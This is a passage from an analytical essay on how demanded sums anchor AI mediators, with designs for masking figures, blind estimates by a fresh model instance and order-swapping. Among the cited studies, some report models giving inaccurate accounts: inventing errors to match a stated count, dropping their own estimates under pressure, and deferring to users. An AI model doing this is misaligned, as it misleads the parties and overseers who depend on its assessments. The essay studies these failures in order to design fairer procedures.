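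Denying all fault works in a similar way. Suppose the supplier privately thinks it was 40% to blame for a 40,000-euro loss because it sent the wrong bolts, while the buyer, who may have overloaded the shelves, puts the supplier's share at 100%. If the supplier admitted its 40%, a model that chose the midpoint would assign it 70% of the loss, or 28,000 euros. If the supplier admitted nothing, the midpoint would be 50%, or 20,000 euros. The denial would save the supplier 8,000 euros without any figures in its submission, so software that removed every sum of money from the file would not prevent this.

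An absolute position on fault or custody can be correct, so it is not in itself a sign of bad faith. A supplier who did nothing wrong should deny everything, and a parent whose former partner is violent may be right to ask for sole custody. A model that marked parties down for taking absolute positions, or that always looked for the middle, would sometimes penalize the party who was right.

Other positions have no scale, as when one party insists on a public apology and the other refuses to discuss one. A model can't average these positions, but insisting on an apology could still affect the outcome by changing which terms the model considers. A tester could write two versions of a submission, one in which the party insists on an apology and one in which the party says it would welcome one, and count how often the model's proposals include an apology. Hale and Gratch's jersey experiment came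 fairly close to this kind of dispute, but their AI mediator did not recommend terms. The jury and pricing experiments all used figures, so they don't test this effect either.

Manning (2026), drawing on experience as a mediator, writes in *Skipping the dance* that a party sometimes makes a very high demand to insist that the other side recognise a wrong before any compromise. Manning thinks bargaining won't shift such a figure, but a chance to be heard may. After an extreme opening, Manning advises asking the party what the number includes and whether there is flexibility in how the other side might pay.

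The shelving buyer may demand 240,000 euros mainly out of anger that the supplier never called after the collapse. If a model responds by adding 18,000 euros to its recommendation, it charges the supplier for a loss that didn't happen and leaves out the apology that might have settled the case. A model that correctly ignored the number would still leave out the apology unless it also identified why the buyer demanded so much.

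## Why rewriting a submission leaves the anchor in place

If anger is behind a demand, an operator might have a second model rewrite each submission calmly before the mediator reads it. *Meaning-preserving rewriting* restates a submission in neutral words while keeping every claim it makes. Removing insults has some value. Hale and Gratch cite an analysis of online disputes in which the parties were less likely to reach a resolution when one of them attacked the other's dignity. But there is a simple argument that rewriting won't remove an anchor:

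1. The amount a party demands is part of what the party claims.
2. Meaning-preserving rewriting keeps every claim.
3. The pull on the recommendation comes from the number more than from the words around it.

If all of this is true, rewriting a submission removes the heated language, but the anchor still influences the mediator. This conclusion mostly holds, although the claim about numbers and words is too strong.

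### Whether the amount is part of the claim

A demand is a request, which isn't quite the same as an assertion. A buyer who asks for 240,000 euros and expects to settle for 50,000 may not be claiming to have lost 240,000. So a rewriter can arguably drop the figure without dropping any claim of fact. If the buyer really wants the supplier to admit it did wrong, as Manning thinks some parties do, a sentence about the missing apology might convey the buyer's meaning better than the number.

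However, the rewriter would have to guess what the buyer meant, and a wrong guess could cost the buyer money where the demand caps the award. The figure is clearly part of the claim in an arbitration, and slightly less clearly in a mediation, where it may be only an opening move.

### Whether rewriting keeps every claim

Meaning-preserving rewriting keeps every claim by definition, but a real rewriter may not. Figures are easy to preserve. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating models, the simulated opponent's program sets a price before a language model writes the message around it. The message can be more or less aggressive, polite or wordy, but the instructions tell the model to "repeat that exact price string" and add no new information.

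Claims in prose are harder to protect. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, raises the concern that models' preference for a positive tone could change an argument's meaning, even turning an argument against something into one in favour of it. In the shelving dispute, "the supplier ignored three calls" might become "the supplier was difficult to reach", which drops the accusation. The 240,000 would probably stay, because a number is easy to copy, so a careless rewriter could keep the anchor while weakening the facts the mediator needs to judge it.

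### Whether the number matters more than the words

Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, tested different wordings on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Shalankin printed a line such as "Rate this image as 8/10" on each of a set of street photographs, then had six models rate their visual appeal from 0 to 10. The printed number shifted the ratings of all six. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to give a score without any analysis, it returned exactly the printed number whenever that was 2, 4, 6 or 8.

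Shalankin then gave three of the smaller models the same numbers in four wordings: "Rate this image as 8/10", "Score: 8/10", "Another person rated this 8/10" and just "8/10". "Score" had the largest effect, and "Another person rated this" generally had the smallest. When the printed number was 2, Gemma-4-E4B lowered its rating by 0.57 points after "Score" and by 0.28 after "Another person rated this". Every wording had a significant effect across the three models together, but the bare "8/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B.

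Wording can therefore halve the effect of a number, and in one model it removed any measurable effect. Valencia-Clavijo found similar variation in text. With the anchors fixed at 10 and 65, the gap between one small model's average answers ranged from 4.6 to 9.9 across four prompt variants, which corresponds to an anchoring index of 0.08 to 0.18.

Rating photographs is very different from valuing a loss, and "Rate this image as 8/10" is an instruction as well as an anchor. Still, the ranking of the wordings suggests that tidying up a submission could strengthen the anchor's pull. A neutral rewriter might turn "the buyer demands 240,000 euros" into a heading such as "Claim value: 240,000 euros", which looks more like "Score: 8/10" than like another person's opinion. Keeping the buyer's name next to the figure would be safer.

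Jhang found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved towards numbers labelled random but moved well towards the same numbers when the label called their source reliable. This is the most serious evidence against the premise, but the labels were claims about where the numbers came from, and a rewriter that preserves meaning has to keep such claims. If the buyer writes that an accountant calculated the 240,000 euros, the neutral version must keep that claim.

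The premise should therefore be that the pull comes more from the number and the claims about it than from the tone. This still supports the conclusion, because rewriting changes the tone but keeps the claims. But nobody seems to have given a model the same demand in an angry submission and a calm one, so the evidence that tone matters little is indirect. Wu's simulated jurors sometimes became harsher after emotional appeals, which suggests that tone can affect a decision even when no figure is involved.

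Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, compared a stated number with a similar statement without one. Six models looked for grammatical errors in 123 short passages. Telling them that a passage contained errors, instead of asking whether it did, changed the average count by less than one error in every model. Yang also gave the models an exact error count that was two too high or two too low, a difference of four. Between these two conditions, the counts from the four GPT and Claude models shifted by 3.3 to 3.7 errors, or 82% to 94% of that difference. The counts from the two Gemini models shifted by about 0.2 errors or less.

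GPT-4o found one error in a passage when it wasn't given a count. When told there were six, it reported six, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation. Yang acknowledges that this could be obedience or copying rather than anchoring, since the number came from the person who set the task and not from a party to a dispute. The experiment shows that a number can matter a great deal, but because the wording around it stayed the same, it doesn't show that the wording matters little.

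Asking the mediator to restate the figures itself does not seem to help much either. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the average anchoring score of seven models by only 0.015, which fell just short of statistical significance.

Rewriting a submission but keeping the amount demanded may weaken the anchor's effect, but it can't guarantee to remove it. No experiment is needed to show this. If a rewriter produces different texts for demands of 60,000 and 240,000 euros, the mediator can respond to the difference. The anchoring index must be 0 if both demands produce the same text, but then the mediator can't tell which amount the buyer wants.

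### Precise and round figures

An operator might let the rewriter round the figures, in case precise ones influence the mediator more. Holland & Hart's *Leverage the “Implied Precision Effect” on Damages* already recommends precise figures to plaintiffs and suggests giving a basis for them, such as telling jurors that twice a company's marketing budget comes to $497,328. This links the request to a real quantity, but not to the harm.

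The post relies on an experiment in *Precise Punishment* (Conklin, 2021). In an online survey, 609 people set punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, in a case about a defective product.

| Amount requested | Mean award |
|---|---|
| $497,000 | $387,274 |
| $500,000 | $359,370 |
| $503,000 | $377,108 |

Awards averaged about 6% ($22,821) higher after the two precise requests than after the round one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size, it would be statistically significant only if the awards had a standard deviation below about $135,000. Awards probably varied much more than that, since liberal participants awarded $507,207 on average and conservatives $305,828.

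The evidence from bargaining is more extensive. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), in *The too-much precision effect*, counted 49 earlier studies, all finding that more precise prices were stronger anchors. They asked about 450 people, roughly half of them estate agents, what they would pay for a house. The listed price ranged from a round €980,000 to figures as precise as €978,781.63. The amateurs were willing to pay about €30,000 more for each extra digit of precision. The fitted curve for the agents peaks at about five digits (€978,790, for example) and then falls, because the agents saw too much precision as a sign of incompetence. Across the paper's five experiments, excessive precision did not backfire with experts if the person naming the price gave a convincing reason for it.

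*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a later preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants in which an anchor's precision made little or no difference, which casts doubt on the general effect. The earlier literature may suffer from publication bias, or precision may matter more in bargaining, where a buyer can use it to infer something about the seller.

It is unknown whether precise demands anchor language models more strongly than round ones. Models' own tendency to give round numbers complicates the question. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), between 89% and 100% of the percentages that models gave in investment advice were multiples of five when the models couldn't search the web. If a model rounds its settlement figures in the same way, the rounding might hide a small effect of precision or turn it into a jump to the next round number.

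Rounding the demand would probably achieve little. Suppose the shelving buyer demands 238,650 euros and the model recommends 62,000. If Conklin's 6% were real and also applied to models, rounding would reduce the recommendation to about 58,500, which is still 18,500 more than the loss. If precision has no effect, rounding the demand up to 240,000 would add 135 euros to the recommendation, assuming an anchoring index of 0.10.

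### Five versions of one demand

The same demand shows where rewriting stops preserving the meaning:

| Version | What the mediator reads | What the version leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Heated | "These crooks wrecked my shop and never even rang. They owe me 238,650 euros and I want every cent." | Nothing |
| Neutral | The buyer states that the shelving wrecked the shop and that the supplier did not call afterwards. The buyer demands 238,650 euros. | The insult and the anger |
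| Rounded | The same facts. The buyer demands about 240,000 euros. | The exact amount |
| Vague | The same facts. The buyer demands a substantial sum. | The amount |
| No figure | The same facts. The buyer demands compensation. | The amount and any hint of its size |

The neutral version keeps every factual claim, but it may hide the buyer's anger, which a mediator should know about. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encourage parties to express emotion freely. The rewriter could add that the buyer is angry about the supplier's silence, which reports the feeling without repeating the insult.

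Rounding loses a little meaning. In a mediation this hardly matters, but in an arbitration "about 240,000" could be a problem, because the exact claim may limit the award.

Replacing the figure with "a substantial sum" causes a serious loss of information. The supplier can no longer tell whether to prepare for a claim of 60,000 euros or 240,000, and the buyer could fairly complain that the rewriter had changed the claim. Some anchoring may also remain. If the rewriter writes "modest" for a demand of 20,000 and "substantial" for one of 240,000, the adjective becomes a crude anchor. Yang's results suggest that a statement without a number has little effect on a model's answer, but "contains errors" gives no hint of how many, whereas "substantial" does hint at the size of the demand.

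Removing the figure is a form of masking, a separate procedure from rewriting. Masking must also cover the amounts that make up the total. If the submission still lists 25,000 euros for shelves, 10,000 for broken stock and 203,650 for lost goodwill, the mediator can add them up to get the demand.

### Figures other than the demand

Even a submission with no demand usually contains numbers that could act as anchors. An injured person's file may include medical bills, the limit of the defendant's insurance policy, awards in similar cases and a daily rate for pain. A shop owner's file may include rent, turnover and the price of the original order.

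Some of these figures can imply a large total that nobody states. Conklin recounts a case in which an American jury awarded $58 million in punitive damages against Ford by multiplying 700,000 vehicles by the company's expected repair cost of $83. The shelving buyer could leave out the demand and mention losing 650 euros of goodwill a day for a year, from which the mediator could get 237,250 euros with one multiplication.

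Linking a number to another figure can also make it more persuasive. In an earlier experiment that Conklin describes, mock jurors awarded 11% more when the lawyer described a $2 million request as two days of the defendant's revenue. Both groups knew the revenue, so the comparison gave them no new facts.

Irrelevant numbers may have some effect too. In a 2019 study, Conklin gave mock jurors two versions of a criminal case. One mentioned Eighty-First Street, 31 March and 45 minutes, and the other mentioned First Street, 2 March and three minutes. Sentences were 31% higher in the version with larger numbers, although some jurors might have thought the number of minutes was relevant. *50 Years of Anchoring*, a meta-analysis of 2,603 effect sizes, found weaker or no effects for incidental numbers and for numbers that measure something different from the estimate. This suggests that operators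 should worry more about sums of money than about dates and street numbers.

The sums, however, are often evidence. A medical bill shows what treatment cost, and an award in a similar case gives some idea of what a court might do. An insurance limit of a million euros is no evidence that the buyer lost anything close to that, but it may show how much the supplier can afford to pay, which matters for a settlement. A rewriter has to keep all these figures, including those that could mislead the mediator.

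### Leaving out a low figure

A party can also gain by leaving a number out. Shaw and Larson describe plaintiffs' lawyers who do this when medical bills are low. In their typical case, a permanently injured woman has paid only about $20,000 for medical care and wants several million dollars for her suffering. Leaving out the bills lowers her request by about $20,000, but it also removes a figure that could make the millions look excessive.

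The shelving buyer could drop the claims for the shelves and the stock and ask only for the 203,650 euros of lost goodwill. The demand would fall by 35,000 euros, but the mediator would no longer see the modest invoices beside it. A rewriter can't restore them, because it works only from what the buyer submitted. The supplier could submit its own copy of the shelving invoice, but it probably has no records of the buyer's stock.

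Leaving out a low figure can be fair. Someone with a permanent injury may have small bills because no treatment would help, and a mediator who valued the suffering by the bills would recommend too little. The bills are weak evidence of the suffering, and they may also act as a low anchor. If a model recommends more for the same injury after a tester removes the bills from the file, the tester can't tell from the increase alone whether the removal took away an anchor or useful evidence.

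A mediator who suspects an omission can ask for the missing documents. This works best if the mediator knows which records the claimed loss would normally leave, such as a sales ledger when a shop says it has lost its regular customers.

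## Estimating the amount before seeing the figures

Unlike rewriting, *masking* removes or replaces the figures in a submission before the model reads it. In *blind evaluation*, the operator masks the demand and the counteroffer and has the model commit to an amount before revealing them. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on a dispute about money, but researchers have tested most of its parts on other tasks.

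### The procedure

1. A program or a first model goes through both submissions and sorts every sum of money. An invoice for 25,000 euros is evidence. The demand, the counteroffer and a party's own valuation of its lost goodwill are positions.
2. The same program replaces each position with a neutral placeholder, such as "[amount claimed]", and leaves the evidence alone.
3. A fresh instance of the model, which has never seen the original submissions, reads the masked file and estimates an amount for each item, with a range.
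4. The program stores the estimate and the reasons for it where no later step can alter them.
5. The operator reveals the demand and the counteroffer. The recommendation may now differ from the stored estimate only because of a new fact or a rule that the operator stated in advance.

Suppose the buyer of the collapsed shelving demands 240,000 euros and the supplier offers 15,000. The masked file keeps the 25,000-euro invoice for the shelves and the stock records showing 10,000 euros of breakages. It also includes the buyer's claim for lost goodwill, but not the amount. The operator runs the file 20 times, each time in a new conversation. Every run gives 35,000 for the shelves and stock together. The goodwill estimates range from 2,000 to 12,000, with a median of 5,000, so the program records 40,000 euros with a range of 37,000 to 47,000.

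The unmasked submission shows that the buyer wants 205,000 euros for goodwill. This demand adds no fact about the goodwill, so the model's recommendation stays at 40,000 euros. If the submission also contains a 3,000-euro receipt for clearing away the wreckage, which the program masked by mistake, the recommendation rises to 43,000 euros. In an arbitration, the cap on awards could lower the recommendation.

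Running the model repeatedly is less simple than asking it for its own range, but avoids the added error that asking can cause. The models Jhang tested did worse on Bayes problems when they had to give several weighted estimates. Merely asking for the weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights to average the estimates, instead of counting the estimates equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

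If the masking works, the size of the demand cannot affect the stored estimate. The demand can anchor the mediator only if the masking is incomplete or once the figures are revealed.

### Why the estimate needs a fresh instance

An operator might try to save a step by having one model read everything, write a masked version and then judge only that version. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this shortcut in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They gave GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scenarios that mentioned a person's race and gender. They then added a version without those details to the same conversation and told each model to imagine that it had never seen the original.

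The shortcut removed any detectable lean towards a particular race or gender, but it also moved the models' answers further from those they gave when they actually lacked the information. Christian and Mazor measured this gap in logits, a scale based on the odds of answering yes. The gap grew from 3.85 with no intervention to 7.25 with the shortcut for GPT-4.1, and from 1.34 to 3.81 for Qwen. When the models were instead given the answer of a separate copy that had seen only the redacted scenario, the gap shrank below its size with no intervention.

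These findings concern race and gender rather than sums of money, and both models are now fairly old, so the results may not apply to numeric anchors in current models. Still, a fresh instance takes little extra compute, and an operator who uses one doesn't have to rely on a model's ability to disregard figures it has already seen.

### How accurate blind estimates are

A blind estimate is useful only if the model can value the loss from the facts. The largest relevant test is *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark built on 14,575 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The court can award money for suffering and distress when a state has violated someone's rights, and it has no formula for setting the amount.

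Pu and colleagues gave the models the facts, the rights violated and some details about the case and the country's economy, but not the applicant's claim, the government's reply on compensation or the Court's reasoning about the award. They then compared the models' predictions with the real awards in the 2,897 most recent cases.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting €3,200, the median award in the older cases | €11,006 |
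| CatBoost, a statistical model trained on features of the older cases | €9,881 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning step by step | €10,782 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning step by step | €16,266 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, with research tools | €16,571 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, with research tools | €18,220 |

The language models did poorly. The best of them, Qwen3.5-9B, was not significantly better than predicting €3,200 every time, and its median error was larger (€4,500 against €3,200). Some of the worst errors came from multiplying an amount by the number of applicants. In a case with 195 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €1.5 million, while the Court had awarded €7,500. No demand had raised that estimate, so masking would not have prevented the error.

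The benchmark is probably a harder test than most commercial disputes, where invoices establish much of the loss. Pu and colleagues also point out that several awards may be defensible on the same facts, but the benchmark counts any difference from the actual award as an error. The judges had also seen the applicants' claims, so anchoring may have affected the actual awards.

In a separate test, Pu and colleagues gave the two models with research tools the applicant's claim and the Court's reasoning about compensation, while still hiding the final amount. The average error fell by roughly half, to about €8,800 for both models. The improvement can't be credited to the claim alone, because the test restored the claim and the reasoning together, and the reasoning often reveals that the applicant will get nothing.

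The published breakdown suggests that more than nine tenths of the improvement came from cases that ended with no award. These made up about a third of the test cases. MiniMax-M2.7 had before overestimated them by €21,977 on average, which contributed about €7,200 to its overall error of €16,571. With the extra material, it correctly identified nearly all of them. Its predictions for applicants who did receive money can have improved only slightly, even though the material included what they had asked for.

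Hiding the whole claim also hid whether the applicant had made one. In 36% of the cases without an award, the applicant had made no claim for suffering or distress. Masking for an AI mediator should therefore hide the amount but leave the placeholder, so that the submission still shows which losses the buyer is claiming for.

### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

Masking controls what the model reads, but the order in which it writes may also matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple examined models that justify a label they have been shown. They had five small open models compare pairs of summaries of the same document. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was really better. Two people who checked 100 pairs called more than 90 of them ties.

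The judges saw the pairs in several versions. One had no labels, another labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software, and a third swapped those labels. In other versions, the judges saw a meaningless badge, or saw the swapped labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the original labels.

Tapwal and colleagues tried three protocols. In the first, the judge gave a verdict and then a short explanation. In the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, Proof-Before-Preference, made the judge write notes on those criteria with supporting quotations. It then locked the notes, and the judge had to score the summaries from them alone. These are the results for one judge, Gemma-2-9B, on 1,000 pairs:

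| Protocol | Ties without labels | Ties with labels | Preferred summary 1 / summary 2, with labels | Verdicts changed after the labels were corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 0 | 0 | 1,000 / 0 | 85% |
| Criteria first | 840 | 215 | 680 / 105 | 80% |
| Locked evidence | 937 | 925 | 39 / 36 | 22% |

Only the locked-evidence protocol consistently reduced the labels' effect. Across the five judges, it led to 5% to 22% of verdicts changing after the correction, compared with 76% to 85% under the other two protocols. Working through criteria was not enough, and the judges that did so were the easiest to sway when Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with extra words or made it sound more confident.

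I would not read too much into the labels themselves. With the labels swapped, Gemma still preferred summary 1 in 800 of 1,000 pairs when it gave its verdict first, so it wasn't just favouring whichever summary had the better label. The lock may also look strong because most of its verdicts were ties, and a mediator can't answer "tie" when asked for an amount. But the criteria-first protocol also began with 840 ties, and most of them changed once labels appeared. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and judging summaries is very different from estimating a sum of money.

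The judges could see the labels while they wrote their locked notes, so the benefit came from locking the notes, not from masking the labels. An AI mediator could use both methods. Before naming any amount, it would list the evidence for each item in the shelving claim, quoting the file, and the program would store the list with the estimate.

### Figures that get through the mask

Removing the demand is easy, but the model may be able to reconstruct it from bills, daily rates and similar figures. Some of these figures are a party's own valuations. If the buyer values the lost goodwill at 650 euros a day, the program should mask that rate along with the total. It should keep the sales ledger, which records what happened. A medical bill is harder to classify. It has to stay for the treatment claim because it proves what the treatment cost, but the model could estimate pain and suffering from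 a separate file that describes the treatment without its price.

Models make mistakes when they do the masking. When Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 write redacted prompts for a copy of itself, it never stated the person's race or gender outright, but it left in pronouns that revealed the gender in 18% to 33% of cases, depending on the instruction. Qwen did so in 65% to 78%. Sometimes the models removed too much and sent the copy a scenario without the question it was meant to answer.

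An operator can test for leaks by masking two versions of a submission that differ only in the demand, then using ordinary software to compare the results. Any difference between the masked versions is a leak. This test won't catch a rate that is the same in both versions, so the operator could also ask another model to guess the demand from the masked file. If its guesses rise and fall with the real demands across many cases, that suggests a leak. But larger losses also lead to larger demands, so the operator should compare the guesses with what the evidence alone would predict.

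When figures legitimately stay in the file, the question about them must be precise. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes panels of language models that estimated the average ransom in successful cyberattacks. Their fact sheet gave an average payment of $550,000 and added that 30% of victims paid. Human experts had estimated the amount paid by victims who did pay, but in each panel four of the five models gave an answer closer to $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000. None did so after the researchers reworded the question. The study calls this anchoring, but the models may have taken the question literally. For the shelving, the operator should specify whether the estimate is the full loss or the loss multiplied by the buyer's chance of winning.

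### When the demand carries information

Masking a demand also hides whatever it reveals about the loss. In most disputes, it is better to address this by asking for the facts behind the demand. A buyer who knows that three regular customers have left can say so in the submission, and the mediator will then take this into account in its blind estimate.

For losses that nobody can document, the operator could give the demand a fixed weight after the figures are revealed. Under the Bayesian benchmark, with the values used earlier, a demand of 100,000 euros should raise an estimate of 40,000 by 4,000. A program can do this calculation, so the model never has to decide how far to move its estimate. The operator would also need to set a limit beyond which a demand gets no weight, since the formula fails for extreme demands.

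A hard limit has its own problem, because a calculating buyer will demand exactly the limit. But if the limit is 100,000 euros, this buyer can gain at most 4,000 euros, and both parties can know that in advance.

The demand can also reveal a bad estimate. If the model had valued the shelving loss at 400,000 euros and the buyer then asked for 60,000, the most likely explanation would be an error like the one with the 195 applicants. A sensible rule would be to repeat the blind run whenever the estimate exceeds the demand, or to refer the estimate to a human.

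### The right to have a claim considered

A buyer might fairly object that a mediator who never reads the demand hasn't heard the case. The European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025) require applicants who want compensation to submit a specific, itemised claim. The Court sends the claim to the government for comment, and its judgment must summarise both sides' submissions. A procedure that permanently hid the claim from the mediator could not meet rules like these.

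Courts do hide some figures from judges. The English rule in *Part 36 offers to settle* generally forbids anyone to tell the trial judge about a formal settlement offer, or its terms, until the judge has decided the case. The offer can then affect who pays the legal costs. The Strasbourg court's rules likewise keep offers made in settlement talks out of the contested proceedings. These rules are precedents for hiding a figure and revealing it later for a limited purpose, but they cover settlement offers, not claims.

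A court can also put a value on a loss when nobody has named a figure. In *Nagmetov v. Russia*, the applicant's son had died after an officer fired a tear-gas grenade at the son. The father missed the deadline for claiming compensation, and later explained that he could not put a price on his son's life. In 2015, a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights still awarded him 50,000 euros. The Russian government objected that an award without a clearly formulated claim would be arbitrary. The chamber treated the award as an exception, and the Court's guidance invites applicants to name a sum they consider fair.

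Blind evaluation can respect this right because the mediator still reads the demand, only later. In its final recommendation, the mediator should state what each party asked for and respond to each item. For the shelving, it might explain that the file supports 5,000 euros for goodwill and contains no sales records that would justify 205,000. The buyer then knows what is missing and can supply it. The operator should also tell both parties about the masking before they write, so that neither relies on a bare number.

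### Keeping the reveal from undoing the estimate

The method is weakest when the model sees the parties' figures after making its own estimate. In many of Cohen and Hage-Youssef's conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned its own price for a suggested one after the user asked whether it was sure, and a model that has just learned of a 240,000-euro demand could do the same. In *Scalable Delphi*, one model estimated the ransom at $575,000, then read a summary showing that the panel's average was $254,000 and that one panelist's estimate was much higher than the rest. It cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. The study's method allows for such revisions because other panelists' estimates are evidence, but this one moved the model away from the kind of answer the human experts had given.

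Models may also change their verdicts just because someone corrects them. In the study by Tapwal and colleagues, Mistral-7B chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs when it gave its verdict first, whichever way the labels were assigned. Yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when told that the labels had been swapped. In a fresh conversation with the corrected labels, it would still have chosen summary 1, so it was probably reacting to the correction.

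A model can accept a blind answer more readily when it favours the user. Christian and Mazor also used 60 disputes, such as quarrels between roommates, in which the user was one of the two parties. GPT-4.1 received the verdict of a copy that didn't know which party was the user. It followed that verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. A neutral mediator has no such user, but one that a company runs for its own customer complaints is likely to have a similar bias towards the company.

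It may matter whether the model believes the stored estimate is its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) concerns two opposite dangers, clinging to a first answer and giving in too readily to criticism. Some versions of its experiments hid the first answer from the model or attributed it to another model. An operator could try the same variations when showing the model the figures, but would do better not to let the model choose the amount at that point.

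In the safest design, no model that has seen the demand sets a figure. After the reveal, one instance reads the full submissions and lists any facts missing from the masked file, with quotations, but proposes no amount. The program adds those facts to the masked file, and a fresh instance estimates the affected items again. This process would let through the 3,000-euro receipt but not the 205,000 euros for goodwill. Because the instance listing the facts has seen the demand, it might look harder for facts that support it, so both parties should be able to check the list and add to it.

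## Exchanging figures simultaneously, and what two opposing figures do

*Simultaneous disclosure* hides each party's figure from the other party until both have committed, whereas masking hides the figures from the model. The buyer and the supplier each send the operator a sealed figure. Once the operator has both, it can show them to the model together or withhold them until the model has made a blind estimate.

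Exchanging figures simultaneously removes the advantage of naming a figure first and stops a party from choosing its figure in response to the other's. Under the American Arbitration Association's timetable, the supplier of the collapsed shelving reads the buyer's submission before writing its own. If the supplier expects the model to split the difference and wants to pay 40,000 euros, it can answer a demand for 60,000 with an offer of 20,000. With sealed figures, it would have to guess the demand.

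### Who names a figure first

Sealing the figures matters more if speaking first helps, and the evidence from bargaining between language models is mixed. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, built AgoraBench, a simulated market in which one model sells and another buys. They compared the average price of a camera when the seller opened at $550, when the seller opened at $520, and when the buyer opened:

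| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.0 Pro paid least when they made the first offer, but Flash paid most. The averages come without margins of error, so Flash's result could be due to chance. All three models are also old. The rough anchoring indices calculated from the two opening prices are 0.42 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.49 for 1.0 Pro and 0.18 for Flash.

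Newer models seem to gain little from going first. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer got 54.1% of the joint profit when it opened and 52.8% when the seller did. The developer mattered far more. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models and 70% for Alibaba's.

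On the other hand, *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that final prices between frontier models followed the first proposal very closely. The two results are compatible, because the size of an opening figure can matter a great deal even if who opens matters little. The close match may exaggerate the anchor's effect, though, since a model that favours a certain price will tend both to open and to settle near it. If the size of the figures matters more than who opens, sealing them won't help much.

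### The order in which the model reads

Even if two sealed figures arrive at the same moment, the model reads one submission before the other. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of evidence affects a model's judgment of guilt. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one block of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence, and reversed the blocks in about half of the 720 trials per model. The models rated guilt from 1 to 10, and in some trials they also gave a rating after the first block. An earlier study had put the same cases to Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people.

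| Who rated | Interim rating? | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and people all gave more weight to whatever came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2, but asking for an interim rating increased it in all three. An operator should therefore avoid asking the model to assess the buyer's claim before it has read the supplier's answer. Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, while telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by 0.39.

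*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) comes closer to a pair of opposing submissions than the guilt-rating cases, which involved neither sums of money nor evidence from two opposing parties. Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, had language models write arguments for each side, and asked 20 model set-ups to pick the winner. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Three set-ups significantly favoured the party they read first, five favoured the party they read second, and the other twelve showed no clear preference.

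The lower end of that range may be ordinary randomness. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided these cases without any arguments, it gave its usual answer about 92% of the time. At that rate, two identical runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases, and reversing the order changed 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in at most 6% of cases. Reversing the order changed 18%, which looks like a real effect of order.

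The newest models may do better. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had language models choose the better of two answers to a question. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two older models. But they also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of system that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. All eight were biased by position, although the prompt told them to ignore it.

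The operator can stop the order of submissions from affecting the result by running the file in both orders and averaging the two recommendations. If the model recommends 48,000 euros when it reads the buyer last and 44,000 when it reads the supplier last, the operator records 46,000. Simultaneous submissions make the swap easier because neither refers to the other, so the file makes sense in either order. The average can still be wrong because both runs contain the same demand. If the blind estimate is 40,000, the average is 6,000 too high.

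### What simultaneity leaves

Suppose that each figure draws the recommendation towards itself by the same share, *a*, of its distance from the blind estimate:

recommendation = blind estimate + *a* × (demand − blind estimate) + *a* × (counteroffer − blind estimate)

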